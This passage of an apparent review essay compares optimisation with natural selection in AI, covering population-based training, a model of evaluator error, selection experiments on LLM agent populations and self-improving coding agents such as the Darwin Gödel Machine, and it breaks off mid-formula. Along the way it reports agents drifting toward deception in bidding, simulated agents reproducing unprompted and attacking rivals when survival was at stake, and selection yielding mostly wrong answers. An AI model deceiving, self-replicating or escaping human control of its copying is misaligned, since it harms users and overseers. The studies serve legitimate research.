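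**Does the population change the environment that selects it?** Beavers change their environment by building dams, which biologists call niche construction. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, argues that language models do this too, because their text enters the training data of later models and their code becomes infrastructure. An experimenter can test for this by keeping a copy of the original environment and comparing the latest variants with their ancestors in both the original and the present one. If the latest variants win in the present environment but lose in the original, they have adapted to something that changed along the way. A second run that keeps the variants' output out of the environment would show whether they caused the change.

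**Who can stop or redirect the copying?** To find out, someone can run a drill by ordering the copying to stop and watching for new copies. Stopping it is different from redirecting it. A farmer can kill most of the weeds in a field but has little say in what the survivors will be like, while a dog breeder can both stop the breeding and choose which traits to breed for. Dogs have evolved under this kind of control, so it doesn't determine whether a population evolves, but it matters a lot to whether anyone should worry.

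### From one network to a free-for-all

The table applies the questions to six processes, starting with the one that looks least like natural selection.

| Process | Do some variants leave more copies? | What decides success? | Is variation directed? | Does the population change its environment? | Who controls copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on one network | No, there is only one | A loss function | Yes | No, if the data are fixed | The developer |
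| Reinforcement learning | No, one network tries many answers | A reward that somebody set up | Trial answers are random, but changes to the weights are directed | Sometimes, since behaviour affects what the network gets to learn from | The developer |
| Population-based training | Yes | A set evaluation | Weights yes, training settings no | Usually not | The developer's program |
| Genetic algorithm with a set fitness function | Yes | A formula | No | No | The developer's program |
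| Animal breeding | Yes | The breeder's choices, and survival | Mostly not | A little | The breeder |
| Competition with no score | Yes | Leaving copies | Either | Often | Perhaps nobody |

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as either selection or optimisation. During training, types of answer gain and lose probability much as variants gain and lose shares of a population, which is why the replicator equation fits simple learners. However, the network produces each new answer from its weights, not from an earlier answer, so it's more natural to say that one network is changing than that a population of answers is evolving.

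*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method in which networks compete during training. The method searches for good hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, such as how large each gradient step should be. Developers usually find these by trial and error. In population-based training, several networks train in parallel with different settings, and each occasionally compares its score with the others'. A network that has fallen behind copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the copied settings at random, and continues training.

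A toy problem from the same paper shows why this can help. A network has two weights, both starting at 0.9, and its score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. One network's settings let it improve only the first weight, and another's only the second. Alone, each can reduce one weight to zero, for a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. But if a network copies the other's weights and its settings then change, it can reduce the remaining weight too and approach the maximum score of 1.2.

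This is selection by Lewontin's standards because the networks differ, copies inherit both weights and settings, and high scorers leave more copies. The inheritance is Lamarckian, since a copied network starts with everything its parent has learned. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the reinforcement learning of language models. It compared a population of eight models with eight independent training runs that used the same amount of computing. The population did better on average on all four benchmarks, which covered puzzles, mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. When training on the puzzles began with poor settings, the independent runs lost their early gains, but the population kept improving.

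Xu and colleagues faced two problems familiar from population genetics. Their fitness scores were noisy, so a model could fall behind through bad luck, and frequent copying would have made the population too uniform. They therefore replaced a model only when it was far behind the best. Their main comparison, against independent runs with no copying, is good evidence that the method works, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from copying the best models rather than from copying in general.

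Even with a fixed objective, population-based training is short-sighted, as natural selection is. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), its greedy copying can harm later performance. Good hand-made schedules often keep gradient steps large for much of the training and shrink them near the end. A population that always copies the network currently ahead has trouble finding such a schedule, because the benefit appears only later.

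Unlike population-based training, a genetic algorithm uses no gradient steps. It alters the variants at random, often combines parts of two parents, scores the results with a formula and copies the best. Its variation is less directed than that of population-based training, which makes it look more like natural evolution, but its score is just as fixed. A method can therefore be closer to evolution on one of the five questions and no closer on another, so a single scale from optimisation to evolution can't rank them.

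The objective in animal breeding is less fixed. A breeder may have only a vague idea of a good sheepdog and may change her mind when she sees an unusual puppy. Natural selection also continues, since a dog that is infertile or dies young leaves no puppies, however much the breeder likes it.

Programs that copy themselves on a shared computer could compete without any score if the computer deleted programs at random whenever its memory filled up. Short programs might spread because they take less time to copy. Then a still shorter program might appear that can't copy itself but uses its neighbours' copying code. It would do well while there were plenty of neighbours to exploit and badly once it had crowded them out. Nobody could have ranked these programs in advance, because the best one depends on which others are present.

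### Lo and Zhao's model of three kinds of adaptation

In most real systems, selection and directed improvement happen together. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model that combines them and lets researchers compare their speeds.

Individuals in the model choose between two actions, A and B. In each generation the environment rewards one of them, the same one for everybody. It rewards A with probability *p*. Individuals who chose the rewarded action have *m* offspring, and the rest have none. Members of a lineage all inherit the same behaviour *f*, their probability of choosing A. A large lineage therefore grows by a factor of *mf* when A is the right choice and *m*(1 − *f*) when B is. Its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

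log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is largest when *f* = *p*. If A wins 60% of the time, 60% of the best lineage's members choose A. A lineage whose members all chose A, the more frequent winner, would die out the first time B won.

Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently its "growth regret":

*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

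The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when behaviour matches the environment and positive otherwise.

Suppose the probability that A wins changes permanently from 0.40 to 0.60, and a lineage still chooses A 40% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its growth regret is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) = 0.2433 − 0.1622 = 0.0811. A lineage that chooses A 60% of the time gains about 8.4% on it in a typical generation (e^0.0811 ≈ 1.084).

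Lo and Zhao start with a population in which one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and let it adapt in three ways.

In **Darwinian adaptation**, behaviour never changes within a lineage. The well-adapted lineage becomes more common, by a rule with the same form as Bayes' rule. At 8% per generation, it needs roughly 114 generations to match the other lineage in size, and longer if it starts out rarer. The model has no mutation, so the population never adapts if no lineage starts with the right behaviour.

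In **Lamarckian adaptation**, the badly adapted lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, then passes the improvement on. The population can therefore adapt even if no member had the best behaviour at first.

In **agent-directed adaptation**, the badly adapted lineage first generates *n* variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction, at most ρ, of the gap to the best behaviour. An outside evaluator picks the variant that comes closest, and learning then proceeds from that variant. The agent chooses *n*.

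With λ = 0.10, ρ = 0.5 and one variant per generation, cutting growth regret to 1% of its initial value takes an average of 145 generations with Darwinian adaptation, 22 with Lamarckian adaptation and 6.2 with agent-directed adaptation. Agent-directed adaptation takes 4.1 generations with five variants and still takes about 3.7 with twenty, because even the best variant can close no more than half the gap.

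This ranking of long-run speeds holds only if λ > 1 − e^−Δ, where Δ is the growth regret just after the change. In the example, the threshold is 1 − e^−0.0811 = 0.078, so a λ of 0.10 is enough. Below the threshold, a population that learns adapts more slowly in the long run than one that doesn't learn at all. With λ = 0.01, Lamarckian adaptation takes 223 generations, compared with 22 at λ = 0.10 and 145 for selection alone. A little learning weakens selection by making the two lineages more alike, but adds too little adaptation to make up for it.

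The model favours learning and search by assuming that both always improve behaviour, whereas real edits often make a program worse. The figures therefore show how much faster well-directed variation can be, but they can't be used to predict how fast any actual AI system will improve.

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. The agent's measured regret falls exactly as quickly as before, and trying more variants still speeds the decline, but the behaviour converges on the evaluator's target instead of the true optimum. Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.80 and the true optimum is 0.60. The lineage begins at 0.40, moves past 0.60 and settles at 0.80. Its true regret there is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2) = 0.105, higher than the 0.081 it started with, even though its measured regret fell throughout.

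In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake. Selection depends on how many offspring individuals have, not on the evaluator's assessment, so a lineage that still chooses A 60% of the time will outgrow the misdirected one. The correction is slow when the target is only slightly wrong, and it requires some well-adapted individuals.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model defines the best behaviour as the one that multiplies fastest, and people who use AI usually want something else. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, selection by survival led agents to give mostly wrong answers. Natural selection can reveal an evaluator's mistakes about what spreads, but it doesn't help when what spreads is harmful.

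### A difference of degree or of kind?

The case for degree starts from the shared mathematics. The biologist Steven Frank develops it furthest in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). He derives a single formula for how a system's parameters change, whether they are an organism's traits or a network's weights:

Δθ = **Mf** + **b** + **ξ**

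The force **f** is the slope of performance, which gives the direction of improvement. The matrix **M** sets how far the system moves in each direction. The bias **b** covers changes from other sources, such as momentum from earlier steps, and **ξ** is random noise. In natural selection, **M** describes how much the population varies in each trait, since selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary. In Newton's method, an optimisation technique, **M** comes from the curvature of the function at a single point.

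Frank arranges the methods along a spectrum, from algorithms that gather all their information from one set of parameters to those that gather it from a whole population. Many popular methods fall in between. For example, Adam, which developers often use to train neural networks, draws on a history of past steps in place of a population. As a population's members become more alike, the equation for selection gradually turns into the equation for adjusting one individual. Whitelam and colleagues similarly prove that mutation gradually turns into gradient descent as its steps shrink. On this view, there is no exact point at which optimisation becomes evolution.

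The argument that selection and optimisation differ in kind is that two processes can share an equation without being the same. Iacovacci points out that the replicator equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its size and is then rescaled to a fixed total. The equation leaves out mutation and drift, and once mutation is added, it no longer matches Bayes' rule. Frank says that his law is at first only a way of dividing change into parts. It gives the same answer for a population and for a single network with the same average and slopes, even though only the population has lineages that can die out. Someone trying to contain a system needs to know whether it has such lineages.

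Another difference is that an objective can be mistaken, as the evaluator's is in Lo and Zhao's model, whereas natural selection has no objective. If a variant spreads because of its traits, those traits were fit in that environment, even if they are useless or dangerous to people.

The argument that selection and optimisation differ in degree seems stronger on how change happens. Population size, mutation size and the extent to which variation is directed can all be adjusted gradually, and population-based training is a hybrid of the two. The argument that they differ in kind is stronger on what decides success. Dog breeding is better described as two processes acting on the same dogs than as a halfway point, because the breeder chooses some dogs and disease removes others.

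Dalla Riva distinguishes a model's training objective from competition between lineages of models, and counts that competition as selection only if the lineages have heredity, variation and differences in success. A company can train all its models by gradient descent on a fixed loss, while competition that no company planned determines which of them have successors.

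## Experiments that put populations of agents under selection

Nobody controls the competition between released models, and few people can see more than a small part of it. In a laboratory, researchers can set the rule for which agents get copied, record every line of descent, and repeat the run with agents copied at random. Pilgrim and colleagues did all three in their arithmetic market of October 2026, so it is an unusually clean test of whether selection can change what agents do.

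### The arithmetic market

All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. The experimenters began with a plain system prompt for an arithmetic-answering service and had the same model rewrite it "with variation" to make 20 founding agents. In each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents had no calculator, only a tool for submitting a number, so they had to write out their working or come close to guessing.

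Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer, and output was free. An agent had to get 80% of its answers right to break even, and one that was always wrong lost 400 a round and went bankrupt in the third. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per problem. The founders averaged about 309, so a typical one lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth.

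Whenever an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it. The program then randomly picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, had Claude reword that agent's prompt, and started a new agent with the reworded prompt and 1,000 units. Neither the agents nor the model that reworded the prompts had access to the payment rule or any agent's earnings.

The neutral runs had no money. In each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of prompts from randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of the three conditions ten times, for 25 rounds, using the same ten sets of problems. The figures below are averages over the ten runs.

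| | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per problem, first → last round | Founding lineages left | Share held by the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral runs | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

Late prompts in the accuracy market contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". But the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units a round at the end.

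### What the neutral runs explain

Across the markets, accuracy rose once and fell once, and so did token use. To see which of these four changes selection explains, one can pair every market run with every neutral run, which gives 100 pairs, and count the pairs in which the market run finished higher. If the market made no difference, the count should be around 50.

Token-market runs finished with higher accuracy than neutral runs in only 4 of the 100 pairs, and with higher token use in none. Accuracy-market runs finished with higher accuracy in 84 pairs. These three results remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Accuracy-market runs also used more tokens than neutral runs in 67 pairs, but that could easily happen by chance.

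Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, which had no selection. That rise was not significant after the correction, but token use rose too, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out a mutation bias. A plausible cause is that Claude, when told to vary a prompt, tends to add instructions to work carefully and methodically, which lead to more written working.

This changes how large the effects of selection look. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market but ended only 27 points above the neutral runs. In the token market, it fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral runs, because selection there had to overcome any increase in accuracy that the rewording caused.

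The neutral runs are a better comparison for the token market than for the accuracy market. The token market replaced an average of 1.99 agents a round, nearly the same as the neutral runs, while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74. Prompts in the accuracy market were therefore reworded fewer times, so the neutral runs probably overstate the effect of rewording alone there. Selection may well have raised token use in the accuracy market too, but ten runs are too few to tell.

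The lineages support the same reading. Chance alone eliminated about two thirds of the founding lineages in the neutral runs but never left only one. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The accuracy market also ended with fewer lineages than the neutral runs, even though it replaced far fewer agents.

### How a price on words lowered accuracy

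Accuracy collapsed in the token market, which did not penalise wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral runs, so the markets did not create it. It comes from the way the model does arithmetic.

*Response to joint selection on germination and flowering phenology* explains that selection on one trait can also change others, because traits often share genes or a developmental pathway. In the token market, wrong answers spread along with brevity, much as in genetic hitchhiking, except that the link appears in all three conditions rather than arising by chance in one population.

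Even if the experimenters had also charged for mistakes, a small fine would not necessarily have preserved accuracy. At the end of one market, the average agent writes 443 tokens per problem and is wrong 6% of the time. At the end of the other, it writes 160 and is wrong 90% of the time. If every token costs one unit and every wrong answer costs *F*, these agents pay an average of 443 + 0.06*F* and 160 + 0.9*F* per problem, so the second agent pays less whenever *F* is below about 337 units. This is a rough calculation, since a market with both charges might produce agents unlike either. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest running such a market as a follow-up.

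Brevity isn't always linked to error either, since an agent with a calculator could be both brief and right. The experimenters chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that models do better at it when they write out their working, so the result is more a demonstration of a mechanism than a surprise. Anyone designing a real market faces the harder problem of finding such links before selection acts on them.

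### Natural selection or a fitness function?

The agents didn't know the payment rule, so scheming can't explain the result. But their ignorance doesn't make the process natural selection, because animals under selective breeding also don't know which traits the breeder wants.

An artificial environment does not rule out natural selection, as biologists who run evolution experiments use the term. In a review of experiments on nematode worms, *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, Teotónio, Estes and colleagues (2017) count it as natural selection when researchers expose larvae to a heat shock and let the survivors breed, and as artificial selection when researchers select worms for large or small bodies. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, likewise treats the adaptation of bacteria in his laboratory over almost 30 years as natural selection.

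The arithmetic market has elements of both kinds of selection. Bankruptcy works like the heat shock, because it removes agents that can't cover their costs. Letting only the five most profitable agents supply new prompts is more like choosing worms by size, because a program ranks the candidates and decides which to copy. A market would come closer to natural selection if each agent had to pay for its own copies out of its profits, with no ranking.

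The experimenters also wrote the payment formula in advance, and an agent that writes 90 tokens earns 10 units regardless of what its rivals do. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that their design is "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". It does seem to be artificial selection, carried out by a program using a fixed formula. The fall in accuracy is consistent with this, because breeders also get traits they didn't select for.

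Differences in copying changed the population, whatever we call the process. But the experiment can't show that a copying rule like this one would arise unless someone wrote it.

The neutral runs are in one respect better than any possible with animals, because prompts cannot adapt to random removal by breeding earlier. In *Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality*, Diaz Pauli, Mach and colleagues (2026) spent ten years removing guppies from tanks, taking mainly large fish from some tanks, mainly small fish from others and fish of any size from the rest. They point out that even random removal is not neutral, because a fish that may die at any time does better to breed early.

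### The donor game

In an earlier experiment, an agent's success depended on the other agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play the donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, may give any share of its units to the other. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. All the agents gain if everyone gives, but each agent does best by keeping its own units and accepting units from others.

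The same two agents never meet twice, so a recipient can't return the favour, but donors can reward a good reputation. They see how much the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, how much its partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

After each game, the program kept the six richest agents and discarded the rest. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models. Newer models have since replaced all three.

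Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations, while those on GPT-4o gave less and less. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little overall improvement, and several of its runs improved and then crashed. Cooperation grew in only three of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents in those runs had given away 50%, 53% and 54% of their holdings on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where cooperation failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population cannot become cooperative if its initial giving is below some threshold, though five runs are limited evidence for this.

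In another version of the experiment, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Claude populations did better with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and made one another much poorer.

Much of the rise in generosity among Claude agents and the fall among GPT-4o agents may have come from transmission, in the terms of the Price equation, rather than from selection. The experiment had no neutral control, and new agents did not copy the survivors' advice, which the prompt told them to modify. They also knew that the aim was to accumulate units and that the best half would survive. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

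There is also some sign of selection. In the most successful Claude run, the survivors had been more generous than the discarded agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as apparently quite weak and say it would take a further experiment to rule out a bias in how new agents write strategies. Such an experiment could choose the survivors at random and shuffle the scores shown to newcomers. If Claude populations still became generous, selection could not be the reason.

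### Copying better-paid neighbours

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. The users looked at one another's results and sometimes switched to a more successful set-up, so selection happened without a central program picking the winners.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies for three games, with instructions to be selfish for some strategies and altruistic or "collective" for others. The same models then turned the strategies into 9,216 Python programs. These programs played the games without calling a model, which made such large populations practical but means the players are not agents in the usual sense.

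In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all *n* players. A player who contributes gets back 2/*n* of a unit from their own contribution, so they lose 0.5 units in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes, and players who don't contribute keep an extra unit. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows, and greedy players take twice as much as restrained ones. If everyone is greedy at once, the resource disappears permanently.

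After four games, each user *i* compares payoffs with a randomly chosen user *j* and copies that user's set-up with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(π*ⱼ* − π*ᵢ*)))

This is the Fermi rule, where π is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets the strength of selection. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful neighbour half the time and one whose payoff is 0.1 higher about 52.5% of the time. The largest gap raises the probability to only 73%. The effects of these slight preferences accumulate over 2,000 generations.

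A user who copies a neighbour adopts the neighbour's model and attitude but not the actual strategy, which users normally can't see. The program instead draws a strategy at random from those the model wrote with that attitude, so an exceptionally clever strategy can't spread by itself. Selection only changes how common each of six fixed combinations of model and attitude is, and occasional random switches keep all six in the population.

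The table shows where the populations ended up. Welfare is total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

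Selfish set-ups took over in large groups in all three games. GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction was the most common set-up in two of them, reaching 80% of users in the collective risk game. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to group selection. When half the users are collective, a random group of 4 consists entirely of collective users one time in 16, while a group of 64 almost never does. Groups made up entirely of collective users can earn enough to make their members worth copying.

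The study has no neutral run, but it varies β, which serves a similar purpose. At β = 0, users would copy at random and the collective share would average 50%. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the collective share was 23% at β = 0.25, 11% at β = 1 and 4% at β = 4. This steady fall as β rises is good evidence that selection caused the decline.

The labels "collective" and "selfish" can be misleading, though. In the common pool game with groups of 4, stronger selection cut the share of collective users to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94% because Gemini's "selfish" strategies, which had taken over, limit what they take from the pool quite well in small groups.

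This simulation is closer to natural selection than the arithmetic market is in two respects. Nobody picks winners for the whole population, and a strategy's payoff depends on which other strategies are being played. But the researchers wrote the games and the copying rule, and used a formula to represent the users. Willis and colleagues say their analysis concerns the direction of such pressures and leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

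### A result that points the other way

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated an older experiment by Willis and colleagues with four newer models. Again the models wrote strategies that ran as code, this time for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Populations of 12 players with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes went through a Moran process, which repeatedly copies one player, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and replaces a random player with the copy. The process ends when all players have the same attitude.

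If only luck matters in a Moran process, an attitude's chance of taking over equals its starting share. Here that is 33%, because each of the three attitudes starts with four players. Aggressive strategies took over less often than that in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and cooperative ones won most often in ten of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the strategies from the standard prompt, aggressive ones took over in 2% of 500 runs.

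This advantage nearly disappeared when Zúñiga Bolívar started populations with eight aggressive players out of 12 and reversed 10% of moves at random to simulate mistakes. By chance alone, aggression would win 67% of the time in these populations. It won about 65% on average across the 12 combinations, with a range of 52% to 77%, so selection hardly favoured either side overall.

Cooperation tends to survive in one study and collapse in the other, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the selection method is responsible. The games may matter more, because a strategy in a two-player game can punish the opponent that betrayed it, while a strategy in an anonymous group of 64 can only punish everyone. The difference between groups of 4 and 64 in Willis and colleagues' study fits this explanation, though neither study tests it directly.

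The models' ranking also varies between experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in the donor game, while its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. A claim such as "selection makes AI agents selfish" is therefore incomplete without the game, the group size and the model.

### Change with nobody selecting

Text can change a lot, and in a consistent direction, without selection. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 model calls. Each call rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it. They used six models and 20 starting texts and ran each combination five times. Every text had exactly one successor, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero by design.

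Toxic language disappeared quickly. Texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. To measure the pull of a model's habits, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain brings every text towards an attractor at *I*/(1 − *s*), with strength 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.4, texts of any length approach 1,000 characters. Freer tasks had stronger attractors. The attractor was strongest for continuing a text, weaker for taking inspiration from it, and weakest for rephrasing it.

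A bias that is too small to notice in one step can become important over many. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. A neutral control therefore has to run for as many generations as the experiment it accompanies, because one round of rewording would not be enough to measure the bias.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, found even stronger convergence in computer programs. They ran chains in which a model altered a small program 300 times in a row, and they accepted every valid change. In 87% of chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. A traditional method that swaps in random pieces of code showed no comparable convergence. If several populations of programs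 arrive at the same design, the model's tendency to repeat structures may therefore explain it just as well as selection does.

A pattern that looks evolutionary can appear without selection. In a preliminary experiment, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that stories passed along a chain stayed the same for a while, changed in a burst and then settled again. Biologists have debated similar patterns in fossils, but each story in this experiment had exactly one successor, so the stories were not competing to be passed on.

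Individual learning can also be mistaken for selection. The agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) competed in bidding and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. Across 50 scenarios, they drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could work. This is worrying, but Pilgrim and colleagues observe that it happens within each agent, not through selection in a population. Asking an agent about its plans might be informative here, unlike in the arithmetic market.

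Births and deaths in a simulation don't settle the matter either. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), simulated agents reproduced without being told to, which the study takes as a hint of "intrinsic reproductive drives". But the agents reproduced from the start, so selection in the simulation can't have produced the behaviour. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents attacked one another in 9–14% of actions when survival was at stake and not at all when they competed for mates. The study offers a better explanation for this kind of behaviour, tracing it to the model's training data, which contain many human examples of how to act in such situations.

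### From the laboratory to real markets

The arithmetic market experiment shows that selection can change a population of agents within 25 rounds, including in ways that no one had set out to reward. Such selection requires prompts that copies inherit and a rule that ties copying to results. Whether it happens outside the laboratory depends mostly on who copies the agents and what they look at when choosing which to copy.

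Pilgrim and colleagues argue that their rules resemble ordinary business, where people drop agents that do badly and copy the set-ups of those that do well. Tokens cost money in most real systems, so some pressure towards brevity is likely. Where someone checks the answers, a company whose agents got nine in ten wrong would probably notice and fix the prompt. This is much less likely for work that is hard to check, such as long reports that few people read closely, so the token market may be a fair model of that kind of work.

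Experiments on animals give another reason for caution about the arithmetic market, which used a single model and a single task. According to McGrath (2022), in *Highlight*, evolution in nature takes place under much more complex constraints than evolution in the laboratory. Work on guppies shows that this difference can change the results. Diaz Pauli and colleagues let guppies of all ages live and breed together, whereas earlier experiments had bred fish in separate generations. In both designs, removing large fish led to smaller fish that matured earlier, but the designs gave opposite results for fertility and the growth of young fish.

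A company that runs thousands of agents could use its own records to investigate the question. It would need to log the parent of each new prompt, the number of copies each prompt left, and any agent behaviour that nobody was paying for. It could also choose a small share of the prompts to copy at random and use their descendants as the neutral control.

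## Coding agents and programs improved by evolutionary search

In the arithmetic market, a program copied prompts according to a formula, and the researchers watched how the population changed. Engineers use much the same method to improve software. Some of their systems work on ordinary programs, and others work on the code of agents that write programs. People who say that AI already evolves often mean these systems.

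### The common loop

Suppose the task is to fit circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A person writes a simple program that places the circles somehow. The person also writes an evaluator, a second program that runs the first, checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. The search then repeats five steps:

1. Keep an archive of programs and their scores, which at first contains only the starting program.
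2. Pick a parent from the archive, usually with a preference for high scores.
3. Give a language model the parent's code and ask for a better version.
4. Run the new program, the child, through the evaluator.
5. Decide whether to add the child to the archive, and whether to delete another program to make room.

The simplest search is greedy, meaning it always picks the best program so far. It gets stuck when no small change improves that program, even if changes to a weaker one could have led to a better program. Many systems therefore keep a variety of programs, for example by dividing the archive into "islands" that develop separately, or by using MAP-Elites, which groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group.

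### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the loop to single functions, which are short, self-contained pieces of code. Google DeepMind (2025) describes FunSearch as the first work to show that language models can write functions that help discover provably correct results on an open scientific problem. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite entire codebases. It combines a fast Gemini model, which tries many ideas, with a stronger one that makes fewer but better suggestions.

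According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores enter AlphaEvolve's archive. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that when the archive is full, the system ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some. Engineers have used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres, simplify circuits in AI chips and speed up matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, which Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, describes as a tool for designing better algorithms.

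People supply the goal, the starting program and the evaluator, and getting these right can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months finding which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The objective is fixed during a run, but people revise it between runs, much as breeders change which traits they select for between litters.

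*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines what the search changes in a program, which a rising score alone doesn't show. It draws on 121 runs of 100 steps each, in which four similar systems worked on mathematical and programming-contest problems. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that redesigned the algorithm, made it more efficient or brought in outside software were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The winning program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, so most of the steps went into branches that died out.

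Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted their numbers with an ordinary tuning method, using 24 trials for each program. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final winners of the same runs, 13 did at least as well. On such problems, a much simpler optimiser could often replace the later part of the evolutionary search, but the early steps, which find the basic design, are harder to replace.

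### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes helped instead of requiring proof.

The system starts with one coding agent, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system changes the Python code around the model, including the tools, the prompts and the order of work, but never the model's weights.

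In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code. The modified copy, called the child, attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest agents attempt up to 200. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score. About half of all children met this condition.

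The rule for choosing parents uses an agent's score α, between 0 and 1, and the number *n* of its children that can edit code. Each agent gets a weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

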